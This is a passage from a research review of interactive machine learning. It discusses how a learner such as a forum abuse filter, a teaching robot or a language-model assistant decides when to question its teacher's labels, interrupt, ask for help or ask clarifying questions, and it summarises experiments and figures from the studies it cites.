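The simulations don't measure this danger, because Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues simulated a teacher who could give another wrong answer when challenged about a mistake but never changed a correct label. Real teachers may be easier to persuade. In the experiment by Ghai and colleagues, people who knew little about the task agreed more often with the model's wrong predictions when they saw its explanations.

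The filter may also be confident because of an earlier labelling mistake. *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (2021) points out that sceptical learning checks only new labels, so a mistake that gets past the check stays in the training data permanently. This is common early on, when the learner trusts nearly everything. In that paper, Teso and colleagues propose that the machine support its challenge with an example from its training data, whose label the teacher can then correct. The filter might show the moderator that they had once labelled "see you after the match, if you make it home" acceptable. The moderator could then correct the old label instead of giving up the new one.

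Showing the conflicting example makes the challenge fairer, but also suggests that one of the two labels must be wrong. If "you absolute clown" was banter between friends and "what a clown" was an insult to a stranger, both labels are correct and the filter lacks a feature that would distinguish the two cases.

### When the teacher's idea of the category changes

Two conflicting labels can also both have been correct when the teacher gave them, because people often work out what a category means while they are labelling. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) introduced the term "concept evolution" for this in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*. A moderator may start with a clear idea of abuse, then revise it each time they see a new kind of case, such as sarcasm, quoted insults or friendly banter. People who grade language models' answers revise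 their criteria in a similar way.

Kulesza and colleagues' remedy, structured labelling, lets people sort items into groups within each label, name the groups and put undecided cases aside. The moderator could keep "banter between friends" and "insults to referees" as separate groups under "acceptable". If they later decided that insults to referees were abusive, they could move the whole group to "abusive", whereas with ordinary labels they would have to remember which messages the change affected. In Kulesza and colleagues' experiments, people labelled more consistently with structured labelling. Moving a group also shows that the person has reconsidered a type of case, which is hard to see from individual labels.

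Sceptical learning responds badly to such a change. Suppose the moderator labelled 40 mild insults abusive in spring and now considers them acceptable. The filter has learned the old rule well, so it challenges each new label with high confidence. It would support the challenge with one of the moderator's own old labels, which makes the challenge more persuasive. If the moderator gives in, they return to a rule they had abandoned.

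The methods in this section mostly assume that the target stays fixed. Bontempelli and colleagues allow new classes to appear but assume that the old ones remain valid, for example that a student doesn't move home. Bobu and colleagues leave the problem of people changing their minds to future work. Mirsky and colleagues describe a related problem for personal assistants, which need to distinguish lasting preferences from temporary constraints and notice when priorities change.

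### What separates the three faults

The filter can ask about the disputed message again, along with some similar messages that the moderator labelled earlier. It should mix them with new messages and hide its own predictions and the old labels, so that the moderator judges each one afresh. The likely results are:

| Evidence | Missing feature | Slip | Changed idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed message, asked again | Same label | Usually the opposite label | Same label |
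| Similar old messages, asked again | Old labels stand | Old labels stand | Many change, mostly in one direction |
| Where the conflicts occur | Among old and new labels for the same kind of message | Scattered | Between labels from before and after a certain time |
| Remedy | Add a feature | Correct that label | Revisit the old labels |

If the moderator mislabels 3.5 percent of messages through independent slips, the chance of mislabeling the same message twice is about 0.1 percent. Getting the same label twice for a message is therefore strong evidence against a slip, but not against a misunderstanding of the question, which would probably produce the same wrong answer both times.

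The filter can check whether the moderator's idea has changed by asking about old messages again. At the same error rate, slips would make two answers to the same question differ about 7 percent of the time. If the filter asked about ten old messages and five labels changed, slips would be a poor explanation, because they would cause that many changes less than once in 3,000 tries. Ten answers would take about 35 seconds at the speed people answered the robot in the car-price experiment.

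If the old and new labels both stand but the filter still can't fit them, the most likely fault is a missing feature. The filter could show the moderator two conflicting messages and ask what makes them different. An answer such as "those two are friends" identifies the feature. Adding features until the conflict disappears gives much weaker evidence, because a filter given the sender and exact time of every message could fit any set of labels, including the slips.

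The wrong remedy can make things worse. Rechecking labels doesn't reveal friendships, and it pressures the moderator to deny a real distinction. Adding a feature to explain a slip teaches the filter a meaningless exception. Revisiting every old label because of one wrong click wastes the moderator's time. None of the experiments compared all three faults, so this test rests on probability and the assumption that slips are independent.

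Until the filter has a second answer, it can give the disputed label less weight, as Bobu and colleagues' robot does with a push it can't explain. If the moderator gives the same label again without seeing the filter's prediction, the filter should restore the label's full weight and look for the fault in its own features or in the older labels.

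## When is a question or a request to look worth the teacher's attention?

A question is worth asking if its expected benefit outweighs the expected burden of interrupting the teacher, but the learner has to guess both. In an experiment with a robot called Simon, people taught more completely when the robot asked questions. Two thirds of participants preferred to grant permission for each question, yet participants answered a larger share of the questions when the robot asked constantly. Some recent robots also estimate whether a person's help would make any difference. In a study with 20 people, this led to fewer interruptions and a lighter workload, but no clear change in trust.

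### A threshold from four outcomes

LookOut, the email assistant, had to decide whether to offer help before it knew whether the user wanted any. Horvitz gives each of the four possible outcomes a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. For the forum filter, the outcomes are:

| | The filter needs help | The filter doesn't need help |
|---|---|---|
| It interrupts the moderator | u(I, N) | u(I, ¬N) |
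| It stays silent | u(S, N) | u(S, ¬N) |

If p is the probability that the filter needs help, the expected utilities of its two choices are

interrupt: p · u(I, N) + (1 − p) · u(I, ¬N)

stay silent: p · u(S, N) + (1 − p) · u(S, ¬N)

The benefit of a needed interruption is b = u(I, N) − u(S, N), and the cost of a needless one is c = u(S, ¬N) − u(I, ¬N). Interrupting is therefore better when p · b is greater than (1 − p) · c, or

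p > c / (c + b)

Suppose a needless interruption loses 1 point and a needed one gains 5. The filter should interrupt when p, the probability that the interruption is needed, is above 1/6, or about 17 percent. When p is 10 percent, interrupting loses 0.4 points on average, and when p is 30 percent, it gains 0.8.

The benefit is net of the moderator's time, so the formula covers both short and long questions. A label query that wastes 4 seconds if it is needless and saves 20 seconds if it is needed has a threshold of 1/6. A two-minute request to inspect has the same threshold only if it saves ten minutes when it succeeds.

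The threshold depends on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. If the harm rises from 1 to 5, the threshold rises to 1/2. A user in a hurry loses more when the system fails to help, which lowers the threshold.

LookOut could also ask the user before acting, which adds a third choice. Suppose the filter is considering whether to hide a message, and doing nothing counts as zero:

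| | The moderator wants it hidden | The moderator doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Hide it | +5 | −10 |
| Ask first | +4 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Asking is better than doing nothing when the probability that the moderator wants the message hidden is above 20 percent. When that probability is above 90 percent, hiding the message without asking is better still. The filter should therefore ask when the probability is between 20 and 90 percent, a much wider range than the region around 50 percent that uncertainty sampling targets.

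Horvitz also studied when to make the offer. People reading longer emails took longer to be ready for help, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. If the user ignored its question, LookOut eventually withdrew it, waiting longer before withdrawing when it estimated that help was more likely to be welcome. Users could enter their own utilities or set the thresholds directly.

### What the learner has to guess

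The filter estimates p with the same model whose mistakes it is supposed to find. It gives "I know which bus you take home" a 2 percent chance of being abusive, far below 1/6, so it doesn't ask about the message, even though it has misclassified it.

Higher stakes lower the threshold. If catching a missed threat is worth 100 needless questions, the threshold is 1/101, and the filter should ask about this message and every other message with the same estimate. If there are 5,000 of them, answering takes almost five hours at the rate in the car-price experiment. Every question passes the test because the formula is applied to each interruption separately. But the thousandth question bothers the moderator more than the first, and once the moderator stops answering, asking more questions is useless.

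The filter can't calculate the benefit in advance either, because it depends on the answer. A moderator who can't tell whether two members are friends may have no useful answer about their banter. The benefit of a request to inspect also depends on whether the moderator spots the mistake. A plateau indicates that another label would probably help little, but not what an inspection would find.

The harm of interrupting depends on what the moderator is doing, which the filter usually can't detect. Suppose the filter sets the harm at 1 when it is really 5. With a benefit of 5 and p at 30 percent, it calculates an average gain of 0.8 from interrupting, but the true average is a loss of 2.

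### Questions every turn, on a trigger or by permission

Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, tested how people react to different ways of asking. They had 24 people teach concepts such as HOUSE to Simon, a humanoid robot, by arranging one paper shape above another and saying whether the result was an example. Each person taught in four modes:

| Mode | When Simon asked for an example |
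|---|---|
| Passive | Never |
| Constant questions | After every label |
| Mixed initiative | After a label that taught it nothing, or once more than 80 percent of the possible objects were settled |
| By permission | When the teacher asked whether it had any questions |

The 80 percent trigger fires late with a good teacher. Suppose someone teaches HOUSE, a pink triangle on top of a square, by showing two houses and then three near misses, a sequence from Cakmak and Thomaz's later work. After the first near miss, at most 78 percent of the 552 possible objects are settled, meaning that every rule in the version space agrees on each one's label. After the second, between 91 and 95 percent are settled, and only one feature remains to be tested. Simon therefore asks nothing of a teacher who wastes no examples until only one useful question is left.

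For these small concepts, whether Simon asked questions mattered more than when it asked them. Without questions, only 6 of the 24 people taught the concept exactly, leaving Simon with only the correct rule. The three modes with questions did significantly better, both in the accuracy of the final rule and in the number of examples needed. Cakmak and colleagues found no significant difference in performance among those three.

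The design leaves some doubt about the size of this benefit. Everyone taught in the passive mode first, so some of the later improvement may come from practice. The researchers also paired each mode with its own concept, the same one for everyone, and several people said a mode was easy because its concept was intuitive. The researchers varied the order of the other three modes, but that can't separate a mode's effect from its concept's.

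At the end, participants had to choose between the mixed-initiative mode and the permission mode, and two thirds chose permission. With 24 people, a split at least that uneven would occur about 15 percent of the time if nobody had a real preference. The question also identified the two sessions by their concepts, ALIEN and ICE CREAM, so some people may have chosen the concept they liked better.

In their comments, people who preferred permission said they liked being in charge of the lesson and having the robot's help available, but they sometimes forgot to use it. Those who preferred mixed initiative found it less work and more balanced, but seemingly random questions confused others. Constant questions made teaching easy, "because I didn't have to think", as one person put it, but left some people feeling that they had only a minor role. On a scale from 1 (the person had complete control)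 to 7 (Simon had complete control), the average rating for constant questions was 4.46. People felt significantly more in control in each of the other modes.

Participants answered the largest share of Simon's questions when it asked constantly. Cakmak and colleagues had told them they could ignore questions, and had expected them to answer a larger share when Simon asked less.

This is partly because the robot asked worse questions in the other modes. Simon could request only one change at a time, to either the top or the bottom piece. If the last near miss changed the top piece's colour and the robot still has to test the bottom piece's shape, it needs two changes to reach a useful example, and the first teaches it nothing. Such wasted requests become more common as useful examples run out, which is when the mixed-initiative mode tends to ask. Most of the questions that people declined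 in that mode were uninformative. Some people had noticed this, tested the robot on the object it requested, and found that it already knew the answer.

The researchers suggest that habit may also play a part. A teacher who has run the lesson from the beginning may be reluctant to hand over control later, and even a useful question can interrupt the teacher's plan. The researchers recommend that a robot avoid uninformative questions and establish early who is in control.

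Questions didn't make the lessons significantly shorter. In the passive mode, people overestimated how much the robot Simon had learned, which can make them stop too early. In the other modes, they underestimated it and kept teaching after Simon had learned the concept. Simon could signal that it needed another example by asking a question, but it had no equivalent way to signal that it had finished learning.

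### Asking for attention before advice

A teacher who decides when to help usually has to keep watching, even when no help is needed. Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016) avoid this in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* by having the learner decide when to ask for the teacher's attention. The teacher then looks at the situation and decides whether to give advice.

Both sides judge how important a situation is. Q(s, a) is the future score a player expects after making move a in situation s. The importance of the situation is the gap between the best and worst moves:

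I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Suppose Pac-Man is at a junction where a move toward a power pellet is worth 400 points and a move toward a ghost is worth 100. The importance is the difference, 300. In an empty corridor where the moves are worth 260 and 250, the difference is only 10, so a mistake there hardly matters.

In the experiments, both learner and teacher were programs that played Pac-Man. The learner had practised alone for 100 games, and the teacher had trained until it stopped improving. The learner asked for attention when its own estimate of the importance was above 50. The teacher advised when its better-informed estimate was above 200 and the learner was about to make a move the teacher would not choose. After giving advice, the teacher kept watching until the learner no longer needed any. The teacher could give only a limited amount of advice, and the learner also kept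 learning from its own scores.

When the teacher watched all the time, the learner averaged 3,056 points after 200 games of training, while the next best method reached 2,688. But the teacher had to assess 72,382 situations before using up its advice, compared with at most 6,359 when the learner alone decided when it needed advice. An inexperienced learner asked at the wrong times because it didn't yet know which situations mattered.

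Sharing the decision produced about the same scores as constant watching, averaging 18.5 points higher. The teacher assessed 64,711 situations, 11 percent fewer. It took 140 games to use up its advice, compared with 50 or 90 under constant watching (Amir and colleagues give both figures). On either figure, the teacher had to pay attention much less often within each game, but for more games. That suits a driver who will be in the car anyway better than an expert who has come to a laboratory to train a robot.

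The saving grew as the learner improved. When the learner had practised for 300 games instead of 100, sharing the decision saved about 92,000 assessments, and the lessons took only 10 games longer than when the teacher watched constantly. By then the learner was better at recognising important situations, though it also had less left to learn from advice.

What the learner asks about matters a great deal. When it asked at random, it scored lower and used more of the teacher's attention. When it asked about moves that looked almost equally good, the Pac-Man counterpart of uncertainty sampling, it did even worse. The learner may be uncertain which of two equally good moves to make, but the choice isn't important. For the forum filter, it may be just as unimportant how a message on the border between banter and a mild insult is labeled.

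But the learner judges importance from its own estimates, so it can miss what it has never encountered. In another test, the learner had practised in a game without power pellets. Without advice, it never learned to use them in the full game, because it had already settled on a way of playing that ignored them. Advice quickly fixed this. Asking about important situations was still the best of the shared methods, but asking about unfamiliar ones did better than it had before.

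In all these results, the teacher is a program, and each time it looks counts as one unit of attention. A person who looks up from other work has to remember what the learner was doing before they can judge its next move. They also have no table of expected scores to consult, as the teacher in the experiment did. Amir and colleagues also expect importance to be less useful where mistakes are easy to reverse, such as when a robot maps a building.

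### Robots that ask a person to take over

In interactive imitation learning, a robot learns by copying a person, who takes control from time to time to show it what to do. Either the person watches and decides when to step in, or the robot asks. For a robot that asks, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, measure the burden on the person as

B = C · (L + I)

where C is the number of times control passes to the person, L is the time lost in switching to and from the robot, and I is the time spent helping on each occasion. The formula applies to label queries too. If switching tasks takes the moderator 20 seconds and a label takes 3.5, ten separate questions take 235 seconds. Ten questions at once take 55. The disadvantage is that the filter can't use the first answer to choose the second question.

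ThriftyDAgger asks for help when a situation is novel or risky. A situation is novel if several versions of the robot's policy, trained on different samples of the same demonstrations, choose different actions. It is risky if the robot estimates that it is unlikely to complete the task from there. Threading a ring over a peg may be familiar but still risky, because a small error can jam the ring. The user sets a budget, such as asking in 1 percent of time steps, and the system sets the thresholds for novelty and risk to match. The robot must pass a stricter test to take control back than to keep it, so that control doesn't switch back and forth repeatedly.

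In a simulated version of the ring task, robots trained with ThriftyDAgger later succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts. Robots whose teacher had decided when to step in succeeded in 57, and those trained with LazyDAgger, an earlier method in which the robot asks, in 48. ThriftyDAgger asked for help less often than LazyDAgger, 0.88 times per training attempt instead of 1.46, but needed more human actions per attempt, 43.6 instead of 13.2. By the burden formula, it was easier on the teacher only if each switch took longer than about 52 actions.

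Hoque and colleagues also had 10 people play a card-matching game while supervising three simulated robots. When people had to decide for themselves when to step in, they watched the robots full time and didn't play.

| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
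| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger ask when the robot predicts that the person would act differently than it would. ThriftyDAgger did better on every measure here, including the number of human actions. Watching three robots at once seems to have been harder than responding to well-chosen requests.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that the weak point is the accuracy of the robot's estimates of novelty and risk. Newer methods replace these estimates in different ways.

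In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), the robot learns when its teacher would intervene. The teacher watches the first two attempts and steps in as needed. From the teacher's corrections, the robot learns a score that is close to +1 where its action would differ noticeably from the teacher's and −1 where the actions match. It also learns to give higher scores to situations that tend to lead to such differences, so it can ask before it makes the mistake. As its actions come to match the teacher's, the scores fall and it asks less.

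After 2,000 steps with the expert in a driving simulator, Cai and colleagues' method completed 82 percent of test drives, compared with 58 percent for ThriftyDAgger, which still asked for help on clear stretches of road. But the experts in these tests were programs that intervened whenever their action differed enough from the robot's, as the method assumes. People also step in for other reasons, and Cai and colleagues ran no tests with human teachers.

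Both methods depend on what the robot has learned so far. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, use a separate model that watches the robot's camera images, reads the instruction and estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot asks for help under either of two conditions:

- Over the last 75 time steps, progress has fallen almost continuously and is at least 0.05 below its peak.
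- Over the last 225 time steps, progress has shown no upward trend.

The first detects a dropped object, and the second detects when a robot keeps missing its grasp. A robot that is confidently wrong can still trigger a request, because the estimate doesn't use its confidence. The forum filter has no such observer, but complaints from members could serve a similar purpose, since members can complain whether or not the filter is confident.

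Li and colleagues trained a real robot arm with human corrections on four tasks. These are its success rates without help, before training and after two rounds:

| Task | Before | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger | Reward-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65% | 55% | 70% | 80% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| Move bread from a toaster to a bowl | 35% | 50% | 30% | 45% |
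| Empty a basket | 75% | 80% | 80% | 90% |

Diff-DAgger asks when the robot's policy is uncertain about its proposed action. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so a difference of five percentage points is one attempt. Reward-DAgger was best or joint best on three tasks, with settings the researchers chose in simulation and didn't adjust. With all three methods, the person kept control until the end of each attempt, so the comparison doesn't test ThriftyDAgger's rule for handing control back.

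To judge whether the help was worth it, Li and colleagues divide the success rate with help available by one plus the share of attempts in which the robot asked for it. A robot that always succeeds but asks in half of its attempts scores 1 / 1.5, or 0.67, the same as one that never asks and succeeds two thirds of the time. Reward-DAgger had the highest score in 9 of 12 comparisons, though the measure ignores how long the person spends on each request.

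Reward-DAgger can ask only after something has visibly gone wrong, so a robot may keep missing its grasp for several seconds before it asks. Li and colleagues warn against relying on the method where failures are dangerous or hard to undo. The timing also affects what the robot learns. If a person takes over too early, they demonstrate steps the robot could already do. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) therefore treats takeover timing as a central problem and measures how much of the expert's demonstration covers the behaviour the robot needs to learn.

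### Whether the help will help

A robot can get stuck where its supervisor can do little to help. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, train a robot to predict how much progress it will make alone and how much a person's intervention would help. These predictions correspond roughly to the probability and the benefit in Horvitz's formula.

The robot explores unfamiliar ground, and a person can help by marking a point on the map for it to head towards. It learned when to ask from 134 simulated missions. When the person stepped in after an alert, the alert earned between 6 and 11 points if the robot then made progress and lost 1 point if it didn't. The designer no longer has to guess how likely each outcome is, because the robot learns this from the missions, but the point values are still the designer's guess.

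Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors for three ten-minute sessions, in random order. In one session, the robot never sent an alert. In another, it followed a fixed rule and sent an alert if it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new in 10 seconds. In the third, it used what it had learned to decide when to send alerts. Throughout, participants also had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected.

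| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The learned alerts did significantly better than the fixed rule on the first four measures, but more than a third of the alerts still didn't lead to both an intervention and progress. Workload was highest when the robot never interrupted, because people had to keep checking on it. Participants said the alerts were most useful while they were busy with the photographs. This complicates the idea that interruptions are worse when someone is concentrating on something else, since that is also when they are least likely to notice a problem.

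The differences in trust were not significant, and people rated the two kinds of alert as about equally useful. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the fixed rule slightly more because they could see that the robot had stopped, which was what triggered the alert. Similarly, some of Simon's teachers couldn't understand the timing of its questions. Giving a short reason with each request might help, but neither study tested this.

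This robot wasn't learning to navigate from the help it received, so the study measures only how useful the help was at the time. Most participants were novices, and the results cover one kind of task.

### A button or a pause

If the machine can't tell when a person is free, the person can set the conditions in advance. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* with 66 people solving Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a grid to clear a path for a red one. The machine helped the people in this study, so the results apply only loosely to a learner that asks its teacher questions.

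One group pressed a button when they wanted the program to make some moves for them. Before each puzzle, a second group chose a waiting time, and the program stepped in if they did nothing for that long. A third group had no help. Each puzzle started with a budget of $3, which fell by 1 cent a second and 5 cents for each move the program made. Participants received their average remaining budget as a bonus.

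The two groups with help performed about equally well, and neither made significantly more progress overall than the group without it. People with the timer rated the program's helpfulness at 5.0 out of 7, and those with the button rated it 4.1. This difference was not significant (p = 0.097) until Luo and colleagues adjusted for how often people had used help (p = 0.028) or how much progress they had made (p = 0.039).

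Adjusting for how much help people used and how far they got can distort the comparison, because the timer or the button may have affected both. The researchers also ran separate tests for five kinds of rating and three adjustments, which makes a few significant results more likely by chance.

Preferences varied here too. Some people with the button wanted the program to offer help when they were struggling, and one person with the timer would have preferred a button. Among those who had no help, 10 of the 12 who planned their moves systematically said they would want it only on request, while five of the nine who worked by trial and error said they would want it after failed attempts.

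A moderator who stops clicking may be free to answer a question or may be deciding whether a difficult message is a threat, and the pause alone doesn't show which. Luo and colleagues interpret pauses as time spent thinking, because every second took money from the budget. The moderator could set how long the filter waits before interrupting, to suit how they work, and have a button to silence it when it mistakes thinking for free time.

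## How do language-model assistants divide initiative with their users?

A language-model assistant can ask questions and take corrections in ordinary language, but most corrections change only the text the model reads, not the model itself. Training can teach a model to ask more useful questions. In a study with 76 people, a model trained this way got better results from fewer answers. Teaching a model when to ask and when to stop has proved harder. Assistants can also describe what they have understood, but a description that sounds right is weak evidence of how the model will behave.

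### What a correction changes

The forum filter can only show the moderator a message and wait for a label. A language model can ask "Do you mind insults between friends?", and one answer covers a whole class of messages. It can also restate the moderator's policy and invite corrections. The effect of a correction depends on where it goes:

| Where the correction goes | What changes | How long it lasts |
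|---|---|---|
| The conversation | The text the model reads before each reply | Until the conversation ends |
| Stored memory | A note that the program adds to later conversations | Until someone edits or deletes the note |
| Later training | The model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour | In every conversation with the new version |

Only training changes an assistant's model. The forum filter refits after each batch of labels, so a moderator used to it could easily assume that an assistant learns the same way.

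Even within a conversation, it is hard to tell whether a correction worked, because users can ask the assistant to ignore something but can't check that it has. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mixed-Initiative Context* that abandoned ideas stay in the text alongside the corrections and can conflict with them. Their prototype, Contextify, displays the conversation as a map and lets users switch off individual messages. The assistant can suggest changes to the map, such as moving a digression to a separate branch, but they take effect only when the user approves.

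### Scoring a question by the answers it leads to

Language models often guess what an ambiguous request means instead of asking. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that the usual training data cause this. Training favours the replies that people prefer, but people compare them without seeing the rest of the conversation, so a question looks like a delay next to a confident answer that seems complete.

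Zhang and colleagues instead score a question by what happens after the user replies:

1. The model produces six clarifying questions and one direct answer to the same request.
2. Simulated users, each with a different meaning in mind, reply to every question.
3. A second model answers each user in light of the reply.
4. Each question's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. The direct answer is scored in the same way, and wins ties.
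5. Training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely.

Suppose four members of the football forum ask, "When does the season start?" Two mean the men's league, one the women's and one the youth league. Answering with the men's date satisfies two of the four and scores 0.5. Asking "Which league do you mean?" scores 0.75 if the second model can give the right date for every league except the youth league. Asking "Which year do you mean?" doesn't separate the members, so all four still get the men's date. That question also scores 0.5, and the direct answer is chosen in a tie.

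The researchers tested the method on 1,960 factual questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. The table shows results for Llama 2, the oldest of their three models. F1 measures how well the answers matched the ones the users wanted, from 0 to 100:

| What the model does | Average model turns | F1, unambiguous | F1, ambiguous | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 1 | 25.4 | 16.8 | 21.1 |
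| Always asks, trained on example questions | 2 | 31.0 | 21.6 | 25.9 |
| Always asks, trained further with conventional scores | 2 | 31.0 | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| Always asks, trained further with later answers | 2 | 38.3 | 28.2 | 32.8 |
| Decides whether to ask, trained on examples | 1.12 | 25.6 | 18.4 | 21.3 |
| Decides whether to ask, trained further with later answers | 1.56 | 28.9 | 21.1 | 24.3 |

Scoring by later answers beat conventional scoring by 4 to 6 points on all three models. However, the large gain on unambiguous questions is suspicious, since there should be nothing to clarify. The simulated users had the correct answer so that they could reply consistently. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still hint at it. Real users also usually don't know the answer to their own question.

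The model was less successful at deciding when to ask. Its choices agreed with human judgements about which questions were ambiguous in 53.7 percent of cases, compared with 52.1 percent for random choices. Always asking would have scored 59.8 percent, because that share of the test questions was ambiguous. Agreement is an imperfect measure, though, because asking about an ambiguous question is pointless if the model can't use the reply. The model did better at recognising unambiguous questions that it could already answer correctly. It could ask only one clarifying question per request, so the experiment couldn't test how well it decides when to stop asking.

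### Later methods for asking and stopping

If a model asks several questions, the final answer alone doesn't show which of them helped. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, give each question its own credit. Their method, CIGAsk, uses a frozen copy of the model to estimate the probability of the correct answer, y\*, with and without the user's reply:

credit = log P(y\* | conversation with the reply) − log P(y\* | conversation without it)

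A reply that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 scores ln 4, or about 1.39, and one that leaves it unchanged scores zero. The copy stays frozen so that the measure doesn't shift as the model learns.

CIGAsk also rewards asking at the right time. The model gains 0.3 points if it asks about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 if it doesn't. If the request is clear, it loses 0.3 for asking and neither gains nor loses points for answering directly. By Horvitz's rule for interruptions, asking has the higher expected score when the chance of ambiguity is above 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6), or one third, ignoring any effect on the answer.

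That threshold favours asking. On questions about financial tables, the larger of two models asked for clarification on 87 percent of the ambiguous requests and 26 percent of the clear ones. Before this training, it never asked. But only 16 percent of requests in this data set are ambiguous, so out of 1,000 requests, the model would ask for clarification on about 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones. About three in five of its questions would be unnecessary.

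Asking at the right time doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) trained two models on the same financial data by having them imitate example conversations. Training raised the rate at which the models asked about ambiguous requests from almost zero to about 70 percent. When they asked, only 28 percent of one model's final answers and 18 percent of the other's were correct. Some failures came from asking the wrong question, because the simulated user gave a useful reply only if the question matched the expected one.

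Other methods judge the questions more directly. In software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) checks for redundant questions by having a model try to answer them from the information already available. *When and What to Ask* (2026) removes details from complete requests and uses a checklist to track which missing points the model's questions cover.

Knowing when to stop asking questions is a separate skill. In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), the model K2-Think V2 often worked out what the user wanted but scored far below zero overall because it asked too many questions. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), models had to work out what an ambiguous phrase referred to. One trained model asked questions in every ambiguous case and in no clear one, and it stopped after the right number of questions 98 percent of the time. But in cases that needed three questions, models trained with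 three other methods asked the right number 34, 67 and 83 percent of the time.

The best evidence with people comes from *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026). The researchers hid some of the details in descriptions of photographs and trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to recover them by questioning a simulated user. When the model could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised the share it recovered from 28 to 78 percent. Without questions, it recovered about 14 percent both before and after training, so the gain came from better questions rather than better guesses.

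Then 76 people each described six pictures, three with the original model and three with the trained one. They could see the picture throughout and stop answering whenever they liked:

| Average per picture | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity to the reference description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
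| Gain in similarity of the generated image to the picture | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The trained model's questions were longer and drew longer answers, but there were fewer of them and the sessions were shorter. The gains in similarity score are small on a scale that runs up to 1, and they don't measure whether people liked the images more.

This study is a better test of what to ask than of when to stop, because the model asked a question every turn until the person wanted to stop. In simulations where the trained models chose when to stop, they stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. Training with simulated users who might lose patience gave no clear advantage with impatient users.

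### When the model interviews the user

The people describing pictures knew exactly what they wanted. A moderator may have only a vague idea of what counts as abuse and find it hard to put into words. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview people about such preferences, a method they call generative active task elicitation, or GATE. The model asked one of three types of question:

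- an invented case to judge, such as whether the person would read a particular article
- a yes-or-no question about a general preference
- an open question, such as what draws the person to an online community

The 388 participants had five minutes to convey their preferences about articles, email address formats or when it is ethical to steal bread. Some answered GATE's questions, while others wrote their own instructions. For articles, two more groups labelled existing examples, which were chosen at random for one group and to cover different topics for the other. GPT-4 then predicted each person's judgements of new cases. It received the answers only in its prompt, so the interview didn't change the model.

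On speed and accuracy combined, GATE did better than people's own instructions in 7 of 10 comparisons. Its yes-or-no questions did better in all three domains, although the difference wasn't statistically significant for bread. Open questions significantly outperformed both kinds of labelling for articles. People found the interviews no more demanding than writing instructions, and often less. But the timing excluded the wait for the model's questions, which a user would notice.

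Instructions that people wrote themselves slightly worsened the model's predictions about email addresses. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". The model could follow such an instruction perfectly and still predict the person's judgement wrongly. A concrete case can show where a person's stated rule differs from their judgement, and the person can then revise either one.

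GATE's questions also raised considerations people hadn't thought of. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position*, argue that systems like this still rarely question how the user has framed the task. For example, an assistant could carefully ask which insults to hide without suggesting that threats might matter more. Kaur and colleagues want assistants to point out such gaps, but within limits, since too many speculative suggestions can overwhelm or mislead people.

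### EvalGen and criteria that change

People who build products with language models often have thousands of outputs to check. Many use a second model as an automatic grader, which then needs checking too. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built EvalGen to divide this work between a person and a model:

1. GPT-4 reads the instructions that produced the outputs and proposes criteria, such as a word limit. The person can edit, delete or add criteria.
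2. GPT-4 writes several checks for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for a grading model.
3. While it does so, the person gives individual outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. EvalGen uses the results of its checks to choose which output to show next.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best agrees with the person's grades.
5. A report card shows where the checks and the person disagree.

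The third step is a series of label queries, and the report card is a request to inspect. EvalGen measures agreement with two numbers. Coverage, C, is the share of bad outputs that the checks catch. The false failure rate, F, is the share of good outputs that they wrongly reject. The combined score is

alignment = 2C(1 − F) / (C + 1 − F)

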